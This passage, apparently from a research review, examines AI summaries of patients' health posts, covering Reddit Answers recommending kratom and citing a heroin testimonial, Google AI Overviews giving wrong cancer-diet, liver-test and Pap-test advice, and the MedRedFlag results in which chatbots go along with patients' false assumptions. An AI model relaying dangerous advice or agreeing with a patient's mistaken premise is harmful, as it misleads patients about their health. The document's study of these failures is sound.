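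*AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, October 2026) came closest to testing a current model on the task a patient might give it. The study covers posts about weight-loss and diabetes drugs such as Ozempic. GPT-6 Luna read each post separately, recorded any side effects with the sentences that supported them, and matched different wordings to standard medical terms. When someone asks a question, the system counts the matching posts and links to the quotes.

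On 76 questions about patients' experiences, the counting system avoided major errors in 90.8% of its answers, compared with 40.8% when the same model searched the same posts by keyword. The test favours the counting system, because the correct answers came from its database. Even so, the keyword search results show that citations are a weak guarantee of accuracy. The search produced 81 answers in which quotes or other evidence supported every claim about the posts, but only 28 of them were free of major errors. An answer could contain only genuine quotes and still, as a whole, misreport what patients had said.

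Xue and colleagues also told GPT-6 Luna to ignore every other medicine, including any that a patient took to relieve a side effect. That rule would have kept calcium carbonate out of the carboplatin summary. They also told it to leave out symptoms if the post's writer wasn't sure the drug had caused them, which makes the records cleaner but could discard early signs of an unfamiliar side effect.

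Many side effects get lost even without such rules. An earlier filter used a different model to find posts describing real use of a drug, and in a test it missed 31% of those posts. GPT-6 Luna then recovered 78% of the side effects that human annotators had marked in the remaining Reddit posts. If those losses compound, only a little over half of the side effects in the unfiltered posts would reach the database.

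## Reddit Answers and its suggestions for chronic pain

Reddit launched Reddit Answers, its own tool for summarizing members' posts, in December 2024. The tool answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on posts and comments from across the site, and quotes and links to some of them. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, an audit of the tool, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) note that Reddit promoted it as a faster way to find "human perspectives".

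By October 2025, people could also come across these answers without asking for them, because Reddit's mobile app was placing links to "Related Answers" under posts, including those in medical communities.

### The kratom suggestion

That month, a healthcare worker saw one of these links under a thread in the Reddit community r/FamilyMedicine. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that the linked answer, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom, a herbal extract from the leaves of a tree. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes the worker as saying that the first post cited in the answer urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high-dose kratom.

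The US Food and Drug Administration warns consumers not to use kratom because of the risk of liver damage, seizures and addiction. The Drug Enforcement Administration had not made it a controlled substance when 404 Media published its report, but some states ban it. The Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, calls it "unsafe and ineffective". Kratom was also an odd suggestion for someone avoiding opioids, since its main active compounds act on the same receptors as opioids. The advice to stop prescribed medication is also risky, because people who have taken opioids for a long time can go into withdrawal if they stop suddenly.

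### The answers about heroin and newborn fever

The healthcare worker then asked Reddit Answers about the medical uses of heroin and described two answers. One contained a warning about addiction and links to crisis and recovery resources. The other linked to a post whose writer said heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain. According to the worker, the post encouraged people to use heroin instead of their prescribed medication.

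Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* quotes part of what appears to be the second answer. The answer says that heroin and other strong narcotics "are sometimes used in pain management", but that their use is controversial and strictly regulated. It then describes one Redditor who reported becoming addicted to heroin but also said, "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances."

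The answer attributes the story to one person and doesn't tell readers to take heroin. But its opening is wrong for an American reader, because US law classes heroin as a drug with no accepted medical use. It would be closer to the truth in Britain, where doctors can prescribe heroin under the name diamorphine. The answer also mentions that many Redditors discuss the difficulties of prescribing opioids for chronic pain. This detail is arguably misplaced in an answer about heroin, because readers could mistake a debate about prescription drugs for one about whether heroin is a reasonable choice.

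Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* attributes the report of the problem to a moderator, one of the volunteers who enforce a community's rules. It adds that the moderator also received advice about fever in newborns, some of it accurate and some potentially dangerous. Engadget doesn't print that answer, so readers can't tell which parts were wrong. A baby under three months old with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent medical assessment, and advice that delays it could do serious harm. A parent who recognises the accurate parts may be more inclined to trust the rest.

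Only the kratom answer appeared unprompted; the answers about heroin and newborn fever came after someone asked. This affects who is at risk. Someone has to be thinking about heroin already to ask about its medical uses, but the kratom link could reach a patient who had never heard of kratom and had only opened a thread about something else. BroBible's *Yet Another Reason Not To Trust AI* mistakenly places the heroin suggestion in the unprompted answer about avoiding opioids.

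Reports also differ on where the advice to stop prescribed medication appeared. Engadget attributes it to Reddit Answers, while the healthcare worker attributed it to the first post that the answer cited. If the advice was only in the post, a more careful model would not have kept it from readers, because the answer would still have linked to the post. Reddit would have had to keep the post out of the results.

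### How a story gets separated from its thread

Goyal and colleagues examined each step between a question and its answer. They based 10,000 questions on posts in 20 communities, including r/AskDocs, where people seek medical advice, and put each question to Reddit Answers three times. They then compared the 30,000 answers with 14.68 million comments from the threads that Reddit Answers had retrieved. Because they tested typed questions in 2026 and did not include r/FamilyMedicine, their results show how the feature generally works but not exactly what happened in October 2025.

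The system first looks for posts that match the question. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and fewer than one in five of the fetched posts came from the community where the question originated, so an answer under a thread in r/FamilyMedicine could consist mostly of posts from other communities. A close match does not mean the advice is safe. For example, a post that urges people to replace their painkillers with kratom closely matches a question about managing pain without opioids.

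The system then chooses comments from the threads, and it strongly favours popular ones. The median comment it chose had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread. Of the chosen comments, 0.53% had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments. This filters out some bad advice, but votes only measure what the thread's readers liked, so a glowing account of kratom may score well in a community of kratom enthusiasts.

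Warnings are easily lost at this stage. Of the comments the system chose, 92% replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. People who object to a comment usually reply to it, so "I tried this and ended up in hospital" would be one level down and would probably not appear in the answer. The system also almost never used comments that moderators had marked as official or pinned. Many of these are probably routine reminders of the rules, but a pinned warning about a dangerous drug would be left out too.

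Finally, the model rewrites the comments it has chosen. In a comparison of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. As a result, one person's account of kratom could read as general advice, like the remark about B12 injections in the invented thread on tiredness. The problem isn't limited to Reddit, because when GPT-5 answered the same questions from a web search, it also used far fewer of these words than the comments did. But it matters more in a product whose main attraction is other people's experience.

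The heroin answer quoted the commenter's own words but lost much of their meaning. "Those instances" must refer to something earlier in the comment, perhaps an emergency or a period without prescribed medication, but the passage that Futurism prints doesn't explain what. A member reading the original thread could check the earlier lines and see whether anyone had objected, while someone reading the answer would have to follow the link. The quotation was also unusual compared with the results of the 2026 audit, in which the system tended to select formal comments that told people what to do over personal accounts.

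The audit may explain why one heroin answer offered crisis resources and the other a testimonial. When Goyal and colleagues repeated a question from one of the larger communities, the system fetched exactly the same posts only 41.8% of the time, compared with 24.6% for smaller communities. When the posts were the same, the answers were usually almost identical. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different advice because the system fetched different posts.

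### Why the answer seemed to come from the community

The kratom link appeared directly under a discussion in r/FamilyMedicine, a medical community. Readers have some reason to trust such communities, since moderators often check the licences of clinicians who talk to patients there. But nobody in r/FamilyMedicine had written or approved the answer, and the healthcare worker warned that people could easily think the community endorsed it.

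Moderators can remove a member's comment if it recommends heroin, but Reddit gave them no setting to hide the related answers that its app added to the page. According to Engadget, several moderators of health communities also complained that they had no way to flag a wrong answer. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine posted an announcement at the top of their page, writing "We do NOT and CANNOT endorse Reddit Answers at this time" and urging members to disregard its answers. A reader who opened a single thread in the app might never have seen the announcement.

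The healthcare worker asked Reddit to disable the feature in medical and mental health communities or let their moderators opt out, and also asked for better filters for health questions. A Reddit employee replied in mid-October that the company had changed where the answers appeared and would keep adjusting. Reddit told 404 Media that related answers on "sensitive topics" would no longer appear on the pages where people read conversations. Engadget asked which topics this covered but had received no reply when it published its report.

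Futurism describes the change as a patch that stops the AI from commenting on controversial topics. Reddit's statement is narrower and covers only where links appear. The change could keep a kratom suggestion from appearing under a doctor's post, but nothing in the statement indicates that someone who typed a question about heroin or a feverish baby would get a different answer. Reddit also said the feature excludes some mature topics and material from private, quarantined and adult communities. Those exclusions would not cover a dangerous testimonial in an ordinary public community.

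Moderators still seem to have no way to turn off AI answers in their communities. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Reddit's announcements, includes monthly lists of changes from July to October 2026, and none mentions such an option. Reddit has also been testing more places to show AI-written text. In September it announced a trial of an "Ask" tab in search results, which summarizes what people on Reddit think. In another trial, which includes health and beauty products, the app highlights product names in members' conversations. Tapping a name opens an AI summary of what people have written about the product, in some cases with a link to buy it. Such a summary could again appear to have the community's approval.

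### How Reddit Answers handles health questions in late 2026

Reddit Answers still responds to nearly all health questions. In the September 2026 audit, it refused roughly 106 of 10,000 questions, or about 1%. Six of the 20 communities were about physical or mental health, and they supplied 3,000 of the questions. Even if every refusal had been for a health question, the system would have answered more than 96% of the health questions.

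Some of the questions were serious. One, from r/AskDocs, was how concerning a white blood cell count of 28.6 was in someone who had been sweating at night. The upper limit of normal is about 11, and a count of 28.6 with night sweats needs prompt medical attention. Goyal and colleagues printed the question but not the answer, and didn't assess whether any of the answers were medically correct.

Two automated checkers examined 2,000 separate claims from Reddit Answers responses on all subjects, looking for support in the comments that the system had cited or fetched. Both checkers found no support for 8.7% of the claims, and at least one found none for 31.1%. The true share of unsupported claims is unclear because the checkers often disagreed. That share would also be a poor measure of safety, since an answer can accurately repeat dangerous advice from a post.

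The audit therefore provides no error rate for health answers, and the October 2025 incident can't provide one either. The healthcare worker reported a handful of answers because they were alarming, and a question about the medical uses of heroin was more likely than most to produce a bad one. Those answers could have appeared whether one answer in ten was dangerous or one in 100,000. They do show that Reddit's system could put dangerous advice in front of patients, which is reason enough for moderators to want a way to turn it off.

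Even a low rate of dangerous answers could affect many people. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports that the site has 130.3 million daily users, though only some of them will ask about their health. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit offers insights from its Health Summit event*, describes data Reddit itself presented in September on how much its users rely on one another for medical advice and diagnoses. To estimate how often the answers are dangerous, researchers would need a random sample of users' health questions. They would have to ask the system each question several times, because its sources change, and have clinicians judge the answers.

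## Google's collections of patients' advice and what anecdotes can show

Google also shows health advice from Reddit and other forums. Since 2024 it has tried several ways of collecting these posts in its search results, and has changed how it describes the people who write them.

### From "What People Suggest" to "Expert Advice"

In October 2024 Google was testing a section called "People's Insights", which gathered online conversations about medical and other subjects. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search People's Insights For Unprofessional Medical Advice* (2024) reports that the section carried a disclaimer that the posts were by ordinary people who might not be medical professionals, and that anyone who wanted advice or a diagnosis should consult a professional.

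"What People Suggest" followed in March 2025, for mobile users in the United States. In *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up*, Google said that people use its search engine to find information from experts but also value hearing from others with similar experiences. An AI model sorted comments from online discussions into themes, with links to the originals. Google's example was someone with arthritis who wants to know how other people with the condition exercise. According to TechSpot, the comments came from sites such as Reddit, Quora and X. Google didn't say in the announcement how many people had to suggest something before it became a theme, or what the model did with suggestions that a doctor would reject.

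The feature lasted about a year. Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes ‘What People Suggest,’ Expands Health AI Tools* reports that Google confirmed the removal in March 2026, as it held the annual health event at which it had announced the feature. Google said that it was simplifying the results page and that the decision had nothing to do with safety or quality. The Guardian had recently reported misleading health advice in AI Overviews, which gave people some reason to suspect a connection, but there is no public evidence of one. Google's announcement of the feature mentioned AI's potential to "transform health outcomes" in a sentence about all six of the day's updates, one of which was a watch that detects when the wearer's pulse has stopped. TechSpot quotes the phrase as a statement about What People Suggest.

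Two months later, Google brought forum posts back in a different form. It announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) that AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, would include previews of online discussions, social media posts and other first-hand sources. Each link would come with the name of the writer or community. Google's sample screenshot showed quotes from forums, blogs and Reddit under the heading "Expert Advice" (Engadget, *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*). Google then told reporters that the heading varies. It can also be "Community Perspectives", according to MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026).

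MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* criticises Google for not making clear how it decides whether advice comes from an expert. Someone who has often photographed the northern lights, Google's example, may well be an expert at it. In medicine, "expert" usually implies training, so a patient who sees the word above a stranger's comment about blood thinners could reasonably assume that a clinician wrote the comment. The 2024 test had warned readers of the opposite. The new format still improves on "What People Suggest" in one respect, because a quote with a community's name beside it is easier to recognise as one person's view than a theme is.

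It is unclear how often the new section appears on health searches. Google's announcement doesn't mention health. Neither does *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, which Google published later in May. It said a carousel of forum and social media posts was coming soon, and illustrated it with a sea lion. Health searches would give such posts many chances to appear. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. But they left Reddit and Quora threads out of their comparison of sources because their software couldn't retrieve them properly.

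Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, found that in May 2026 AI Overviews cited YouTube more often than any other site for American health searches. Although anyone can post on YouTube, this is weak evidence that Google was relying on patients' advice, because most of the frequently cited channels across the countries they studied belonged to hospitals and health systems, led by Mass General Brigham. The frequently cited channels also included The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel.

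Reddit's relationship with Google has since become strained. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying in July that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit." Huffman isn't neutral, because Reddit sells advertising on its own pages and produces its own summaries. *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by late November, Reddit was appearing in Google's results for fewer searches and getting fewer visits from them. If health searches follow the same pattern, fewer patients will reach the threads themselves.

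### What patients know that trials don't record

Google's arthritis example is a good one. A trial of exercise for arthritis might report average pain scores after twelve weeks, but probably not how to get up from a mat with swollen wrists, which gym machines are hard to grip or what people do on a bad day. Other patients know these things, and their advice is easy to test, since someone who dislikes a particular stretch can stop doing it. Goyal and colleagues give a similar reason for the popularity of online communities, where people can learn what a diagnosis feels like from week to week.

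Patients sometimes notice effects that researchers haven't looked for. In 2021 many women wrote online that their periods had changed after a COVID-19 vaccination, something the vaccine trials had not tracked. *Association Between Menstrual Cycle Length and Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Vaccination* (Edelman et al., 2022) then used the records of 3,959 users of a cycle-tracking app to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated women. After a dose, vaccinated women's cycles lengthened by less than a day on average relative to those of unvaccinated women. The women who posted were right that something was happening, but measuring the average change required a comparison group.

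There is also evidence that clinicians miss symptoms that matter. *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring During Routine Cancer Treatment* (Basch and colleagues, 2017) reports on 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced cancer. Patients chosen at random regularly reported their symptoms through a website, which alerted nurses when a symptom was severe or getting worse. These patients lived for a median of 31.2 months, compared with 26.0 months for those who had usual care. This supports listening to patients, but the trial didn't test forums. The nurses knew each patient's diagnosis and drugs and could act on the reports.

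BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) gives another reason to let people read the original material. It argues that users once compared several sources but now get one synthetic answer without the reasoning behind it. A patient who reads both a hospital's page and a forum thread may notice that they disagree and ask a doctor why. An AI-generated summary that blends the two could hide the disagreement.

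### Why posts misstate how often something happens

One anecdote can't show how common something is, and a large pile of anecdotes may be no better.

Suppose 10,000 people take a drug and 2% of them, or 200 people, get a side effect. Half of those 200 write about it online, which makes 100 posts. Of the 9,800 people without the side effect, only 1% write anything, which makes another 98. Someone who reads all 198 posts will find the side effect in just over half of them, so the risk will look about 25 times as high as it is, even though every post is true.

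The general formula needs three quantities. Let p be the share of patients who get the side effect, a the share of those patients who post, and b the share of the other patients who post. The share of posts that report the side effect, q, is then

q = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

In the example, pa is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and (1 − p)b is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. Dividing 0.01 by the sum of the two, 0.0198, gives 50.5%.

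The formula doesn't depend on the number of patients. With ten million patients there would be 198,000 posts, and half of them would still report something that happens to 2% of patients. Collecting more posts makes the estimate of q more precise but brings it no closer to p, which is a problem for any product promoted on the number of conversations it covers.

The same relationship is simpler when written as odds:

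q ÷ (1 − q) = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (a ÷ b)

The true odds of the side effect are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. People who get it are 50 times as likely to post, so the odds in the posts are 50 to 49. The posting rates affect this result only through their ratio, a ÷ b, which a forum's readers almost never know.

| How likely affected patients are to post, compared with the others | Share of posts reporting a side effect whose true risk is 2% | True risk if half the posts report the side effect |
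| --- | --- | --- |
| One-fifth as likely | 0.4% | 83% |
| Equally likely | 2% | 50% |
| 5 times as likely | 9% | 17% |
| 10 times as likely | 17% | 9% |
| 50 times as likely | 51% | 2% |

The last column shows the difficulty for readers. If half the posts about a drug mention a side effect, the true risk could be 2% or 83%, depending on which patients chose to post. The bias can also make a side effect seem rarer than it is. Patients who die from a side effect can't post about it, those who are very ill may not have the energy, and others may keep quiet about an embarrassing problem such as impotence.

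Some people also post far more than others. The formula still works if a and b are the average number of posts per patient instead of the share of patients who post. If each of the 100 people with the side effect wrote five posts, there would be 500 posts from them and 98 from patients without it, so the side effect would appear in 84% of posts. Five posts each is plausible, given how often the breast cancer patients in Nair and colleagues' collection posted.

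Voting can add to the distortion. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit comments with more negative emotion tended to score higher than others in the same thread. The effect was tiny, and Reddit Answers showed no overall preference for such comments. But readers can't rely on votes to correct the imbalance in who posts.

Counting posts, as the *AskGLP1* system does for weight-loss drugs, is better than describing them loosely because it gives the reader a number. But that number is still a share of posts, and to estimate a risk, researchers need to follow a group of patients whether or not anything happens to them.

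Even an accurate frequency wouldn't prove that the drug caused the symptom. Wood and colleagues (2020), in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment to Assess Side Effects*, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects. Over a year, each person spent some months on statins, some on identical dummy tablets and some on no tablets, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 100, their symptoms averaged 8.0 with no tablets, 15.4 with dummy tablets and 16.3 with statins. Taking a tablet made people feel worse, but about 90% of the increase also occurred when the tablet contained no drug. Any of these patients could have honestly posted that a statin made them ache, but on average they would have been mostly wrong about the cause.

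### What "many people say" hides

A model that summarized the 198 invented posts could fairly write either "many people report this side effect", since a hundred people did, or "many people report no problems". A patient could not tell from either sentence that the risk is 2%.

Summaries can also use words like "many" when only one person said something, as in the summaries of spoken patient stories, or when people were describing different things, as in the gallstone thread.

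A summary can report agreement that results from how its comments were selected. Goyal and colleagues found that the comments Reddit Answers chose had appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for those it left out. The chosen comments were also about one-sixth as likely to carry Reddit's marker for controversial comments, which have drawn both many upvotes and many downvotes. Suppose a thread about a new migraine drug contains ten early comments in favour and ten later ones from people who stopped taking it. A system that selects comments this way could retrieve mostly the early ones and correctly report that most of the comments it retrieved are favourable.

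These figures are for Reddit's product, and Google may choose posts differently. But the risk of misleading readers applies to other AI summaries too. Earlier research that Goyal and colleagues cite found that AI summaries of social media discussions can change readers' impressions of majority opinion and how balanced the discussion was.

Google's newer format avoids part of this problem by quoting individuals. Someone who sees a single comment from a named community is less likely to mistake it for a survey. But the reader still can't see why Google picked that comment or what people who disagreed with it wrote.

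### How stories compete with statistics

Psychologists have found that stories tend to keep much of their influence even when the true risk is printed next to them.

The study that most closely resembles a health forum is *The influence of narrative v. statistical information on perceiving vaccination risks* (Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues, 2011). Participants saw a mock online bulletin board with statistics on a vaccine's side effects and ten personal accounts. In the first experiment, one, two or four of the ten people reported a side effect. The more people reported one, the riskier participants thought the vaccine was and the less willing they were to have it. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that the official risk was 20% and others that it was 40%. The number of accounts of side effects affected participants more than the official risk did. Emotional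 accounts also made side effects seem more probable than unemotional ones did.

Labels on patients' stories may not help readers much. Haase, Betsch and Renkewitz (2015), in *Source Credibility and the Biasing Effect of Narrative Information on the Perception of Vaccination Risks*, told 265 people that a vaccine against an invented disease caused side effects in 20% of cases. The participants then read 20 accounts, of which either 35% or 85% described a side effect. Some were told that the accounts came from a neutral health forum, and others that they came from an anti-vaccination website. Participants rated the vaccine as less risky when the stories came from the anti-vaccination website, but a higher share of bad stories raised the perceived risk by about the same amount for both sources. The study didn't test a disclaimer like the one in Google's 2024 trial, but it gives little reason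 to expect that telling readers the writers aren't doctors would stop them from treating the share of bad stories as the risk.

The way statistics are presented can affect how much anecdotes sway people. In *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions* (2005), Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel asked people to imagine that they had angina, which is chest pain from narrowed arteries. They had to choose between bypass surgery, which cured 75% of patients, and a less invasive procedure that cured 50%. Everyone also read patients' stories, whose mix of successes and failures matched the cure rates for some participants but not for others. Fewer people chose surgery when the stories didn't match the rates. The effect was weaker when the researchers showed the cure rates as a picture made up of small figures and used a quiz to check that people had understood them. Search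 results could include a picture like this, but a quiz would be hard to fit in.

These experiments all used imaginary decisions, and people facing a real operation would presumably think for longer and talk to a surgeon. Freling and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, pooled the results of 61 earlier papers on many subjects and found that statistics were usually more persuasive than anecdotes when people had little emotional stake in the matter. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the threat was severe, when the subject was health or when the decision affected the participants themselves, conditions that largely fit a frightened patient looking up a diagnosis.

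### How accurate forum advice is

Forum advice has a worse reputation than the research supports. For *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (2016), Cole, Watkins and Kleine had 17 people, eight of them doctors, rate 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox. The threads came from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. The raters judged how accurate, complete and sensible the replies were, how useful they would be and how the person asking would probably act. They completed 78 assessments, placing the thread in the top two of four bands in 63 of them and in the bottom band in three.

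The study was small, and quality depended heavily on the subject. Of the 20 lowest ratings, 17 were for chickenpox. One possible reason is that people with HIV or diabetes live with the condition for years and learn a lot about it, while a parent whose child had chickenpox once may feel qualified to advise without knowing when it is dangerous. If so, forums would be most reliable for long-term illnesses and less reliable for short ones that people think they understand.

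An older study found even fewer errors. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006), in *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list*, reviewed 4,600 messages to a mailing list for people affected by breast cancer and judged ten to be false or misleading, about one in 460. Other members corrected seven of the ten, on average within about four and a half hours.

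Popular material on social media can be much worse. Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Cancer Misinformation and Harmful Information on Facebook and Other Social Media*, asked cancer specialists to review 200 of the most widely shared articles about four common cancers. Nearly a third contained misinformation, and most of those could have harmed someone who acted on them. The misleading articles also tended to get more engagement than the accurate ones. People shared the articles, often with readers who had no experience of cancer, whereas members of the mailing list were writing to others who had the disease and could spot a mistake. An AI feature that favours popular posts from across the web could therefore give worse advice than a good forum, even if both draw on patients.

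Accurate posts can also mislead readers about how often a side effect occurs. A reviewer could check all 198 posts about the invented drug and find no errors, but a reader would still think that about half of the people who take it get the side effect.

Members kept the mailing list accurate by correcting each other, but a summary can easily lose such corrections. They are usually replies to other people's comments, which Reddit Answers rarely picks. If Google's system selects comments in a similar way, it could quote a mistake under "Expert Advice" and omit the correction.

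## Google's AI Overviews: cited health summaries that mislead

AI Overviews can also mislead patients when they don't draw on forum posts. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google was showing false and misleading health advice above its search results. Many of the newspaper's examples came from British charities, and some had already appeared in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, which nearly 70 health organisations contributed to in spring 2025.

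### Fatty food, liver tests and a Pap test

Google's overview on diet for pancreatic cancer listed high-fat foods among those to avoid. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK says this is the exact opposite of the correct advice. Many patients need high-fat foods, including all those Google listed, to gain weight or stop losing it. A patient who becomes too thin may not be fit enough for treatment, and delaying treatment for this cancer can make the outcome worse.

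The mistake is easy to believe because the pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, so fatty meals can cause trouble when it fails. But doctors usually prescribe replacement enzymes so that the patient can keep eating. Low-fat diets are also common advice for pancreatitis, which is inflammation of the pancreas. The charity's account doesn't trace Google's list to a source, but if the list came from a page about pancreatitis, this was another misaligned detail.

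Google's AI Overview answered the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with a mass of numbers and little context. The British Liver Trust objected that the first ranges were right only for adult men, although healthy values vary with sex, age and ethnicity. Growing teenagers normally have much more alkaline phosphatase in their blood than adults, because bone produces it too. Three of Google's sources were American and one was Indian, and the trust warned that their ranges could differ from British ones up to tenfold. Units may explain part of the difference, because American laboratories report albumin, a protein the liver makes, in grams per decilitre and British ones use grams per litre. A healthy result is therefore about 4 in the United States and 40 in Britain.

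A patient should compare each result with the range their own laboratory prints beside it, and ask whoever ordered the tests what the results mean together. Even the right ranges can't show for certain whether a liver is healthy. The trust points out that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, and that 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver. False reassurance is the greater danger, because many people have no symptoms until the disease is advanced and may skip a follow-up appointment if their results look normal.

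When the Eve Appeal, a charity for gynaecological cancers, searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests", Google's AI summary listed a Pap test. A Pap test, or smear, checks cells from the cervix for changes that could turn into cervical cancer. It isn't a test for vaginal cancer. A woman with unusual bleeding who had a clear smear last year might decide not to see a doctor, when she needs an examination and a biopsy of anything suspicious. The Patient Information Forum reports that when the charity repeated the search, it got a different summary from different sources, a problem that Reddit Answers shares.

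The charities' examples don't measure how often overviews are wrong. Charities look for mistakes in subjects they know well, and they have an interest of their own, because someone who reads an overview may never visit the charity's site. The British Liver Trust (2026) cites a survey in which 49% of the Patient Information Forum's members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. A member who had seen one bad overview among hundreds of good ones would count towards the 49%.

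The examples in the charities' document include no named patient who came to harm. This is only weak reassurance because, as Menczer argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company's platform, and users have no way to report it.

### What Google removed and what it left

Google had known about the charities' concerns since July 2025, when the Patient Information Forum presented the document to the company. After the Guardian's investigation, Google removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's follow-up story, under the title *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*. Two days later, neither search produced an overview, according to Gizmodo's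 *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

The removal depended on the exact wording of the search. An overview still appeared when the Guardian typed "lft reference range" (LFT is the common abbreviation for liver function test). At the end of January the British Liver Trust welcomed Google's changes but warned that a differently worded question could still bring up a misleading answer.

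Google left up Overviews about cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". It defended them, saying they linked to well-known, reputable sources and informed people when it was important to seek expert advice. However, the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google's disclaimers don't show when the advice first appears. Google also told The Independent that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites.

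That may well be true of some examples. The liver ranges were right for adult men, and Google could presumably find a good website to support each number, but the ranges could still be wrong for a woman or teenager who searched for them.

The MS Society found that a Google AI Overview had presented primary and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as successive stages, when they are separate diagnoses with very different treatments. The charity addressed this specific point on a web page, and the overview became correct. But the charity had found the error by chance, and few charities have the staff to check every question a patient might type. In November, Liver UK, formerly the British Liver Trust, joined other large charities in asking the British government to set safety standards for AI health information (Liver UK, 2026).

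### Questions that take an illness for granted

Google defended its information as accurate and its sources as good. In February 2025, Wong, Ali and colleagues had already argued in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an accurate answer with good sources can still mislead a patient.

The researchers tested AI Overviews and Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose with links, on 178 queries that a patient might type. Of these, 39 were about 13 disputed conditions and 139 were about 28 medical procedures. The researchers ran the queries on Google on three days and on Perplexity once. They then used GPT-4o to check the answers for particular faults, spot-checked its labels and settled the doubtful ones. Google produced an overview for 83% of the searches, and at least one for every query.

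For each disputed condition, one query was just its name, and both systems always mentioned that doctors dispute the condition. The other two queries asked for its symptoms, and only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned the dispute. There were only 26 such queries, so Perplexity's figure amounts to 18 answers and the gap between the two companies means little, but the fall from 100% is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

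Asking for the symptoms of a disease presupposes that the disease exists. One condition on the team's list is adrenal fatigue, the idea that long periods of stress wear out the glands that make cortisol. Hormone specialists don't recognise it, and its supposed symptoms, such as tiredness, are very common. Someone who sees only the symptoms may think they have it and stop looking for other causes, such as anaemia or sleep apnoea.

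The systems sometimes left out information that was in their sources. When Wong and colleagues asked for the symptoms of Schoenfeld's syndrome, another disputed condition, the answer didn't mention the controversy, even though the cited pages discussed it.

A presupposition in a search can be dangerous in other ways. The mental health charity Mind reported that a search for "I'm being spied on", which people may type during a psychotic episode, brought up an overview about identifying the spy and taking the matter seriously. That might be reasonable advice for someone with a violent former partner, but it could make a delusion worse.

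Some of the same researchers later tested chatbots on false assumptions in patients' own questions. For *MedRedFlag*, they collected 1,103 questions from r/AskDocs to which a clinician had replied by correcting something the patient believed instead of answering directly. They gave 100 of these to five models and checked whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it went along with the patient's assumptions anyway.

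| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Went along with false assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50% | 74% |
| MedGemma | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 | 72% | 80% |

The two percentages for GPT-5 add up to 161, so at least 61 of its 100 replies did both. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to get a splinter out. She needs the toe examined straight away, because infections in diabetic feet can quickly become serious. GPT-5's reply contained a warning not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, followed by an explanation of how to approach it safely.

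Retrieving documents, as AI Overviews do, did not solve the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-5 five retrieved passages with each question, it went along with false assumptions in 67% of replies instead of 73%, but it also corrected fewer of them, 75% instead of 88%. Even when the researchers gave the models a list of the false assumptions, GPT-5 went along with them in 60% of replies and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%. The models are evidently better at noticing the mistake than at withholding the answer the patient asked for.

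These results are for hard cases, since every question was one a clinician had chosen to redirect. The study also didn't test how often models correct patients who were right, so a model that challenged every question would score well. GPT-5 judged the replies, including its own, but two physicians agreed with 93% of its judgments in a sample, and using Claude as the judge made no major difference. The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025 and the Claude version from November 2025, so the models people were using in late 2026 may do better.

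### "Why is it safe?" and "why is it dangerous?"

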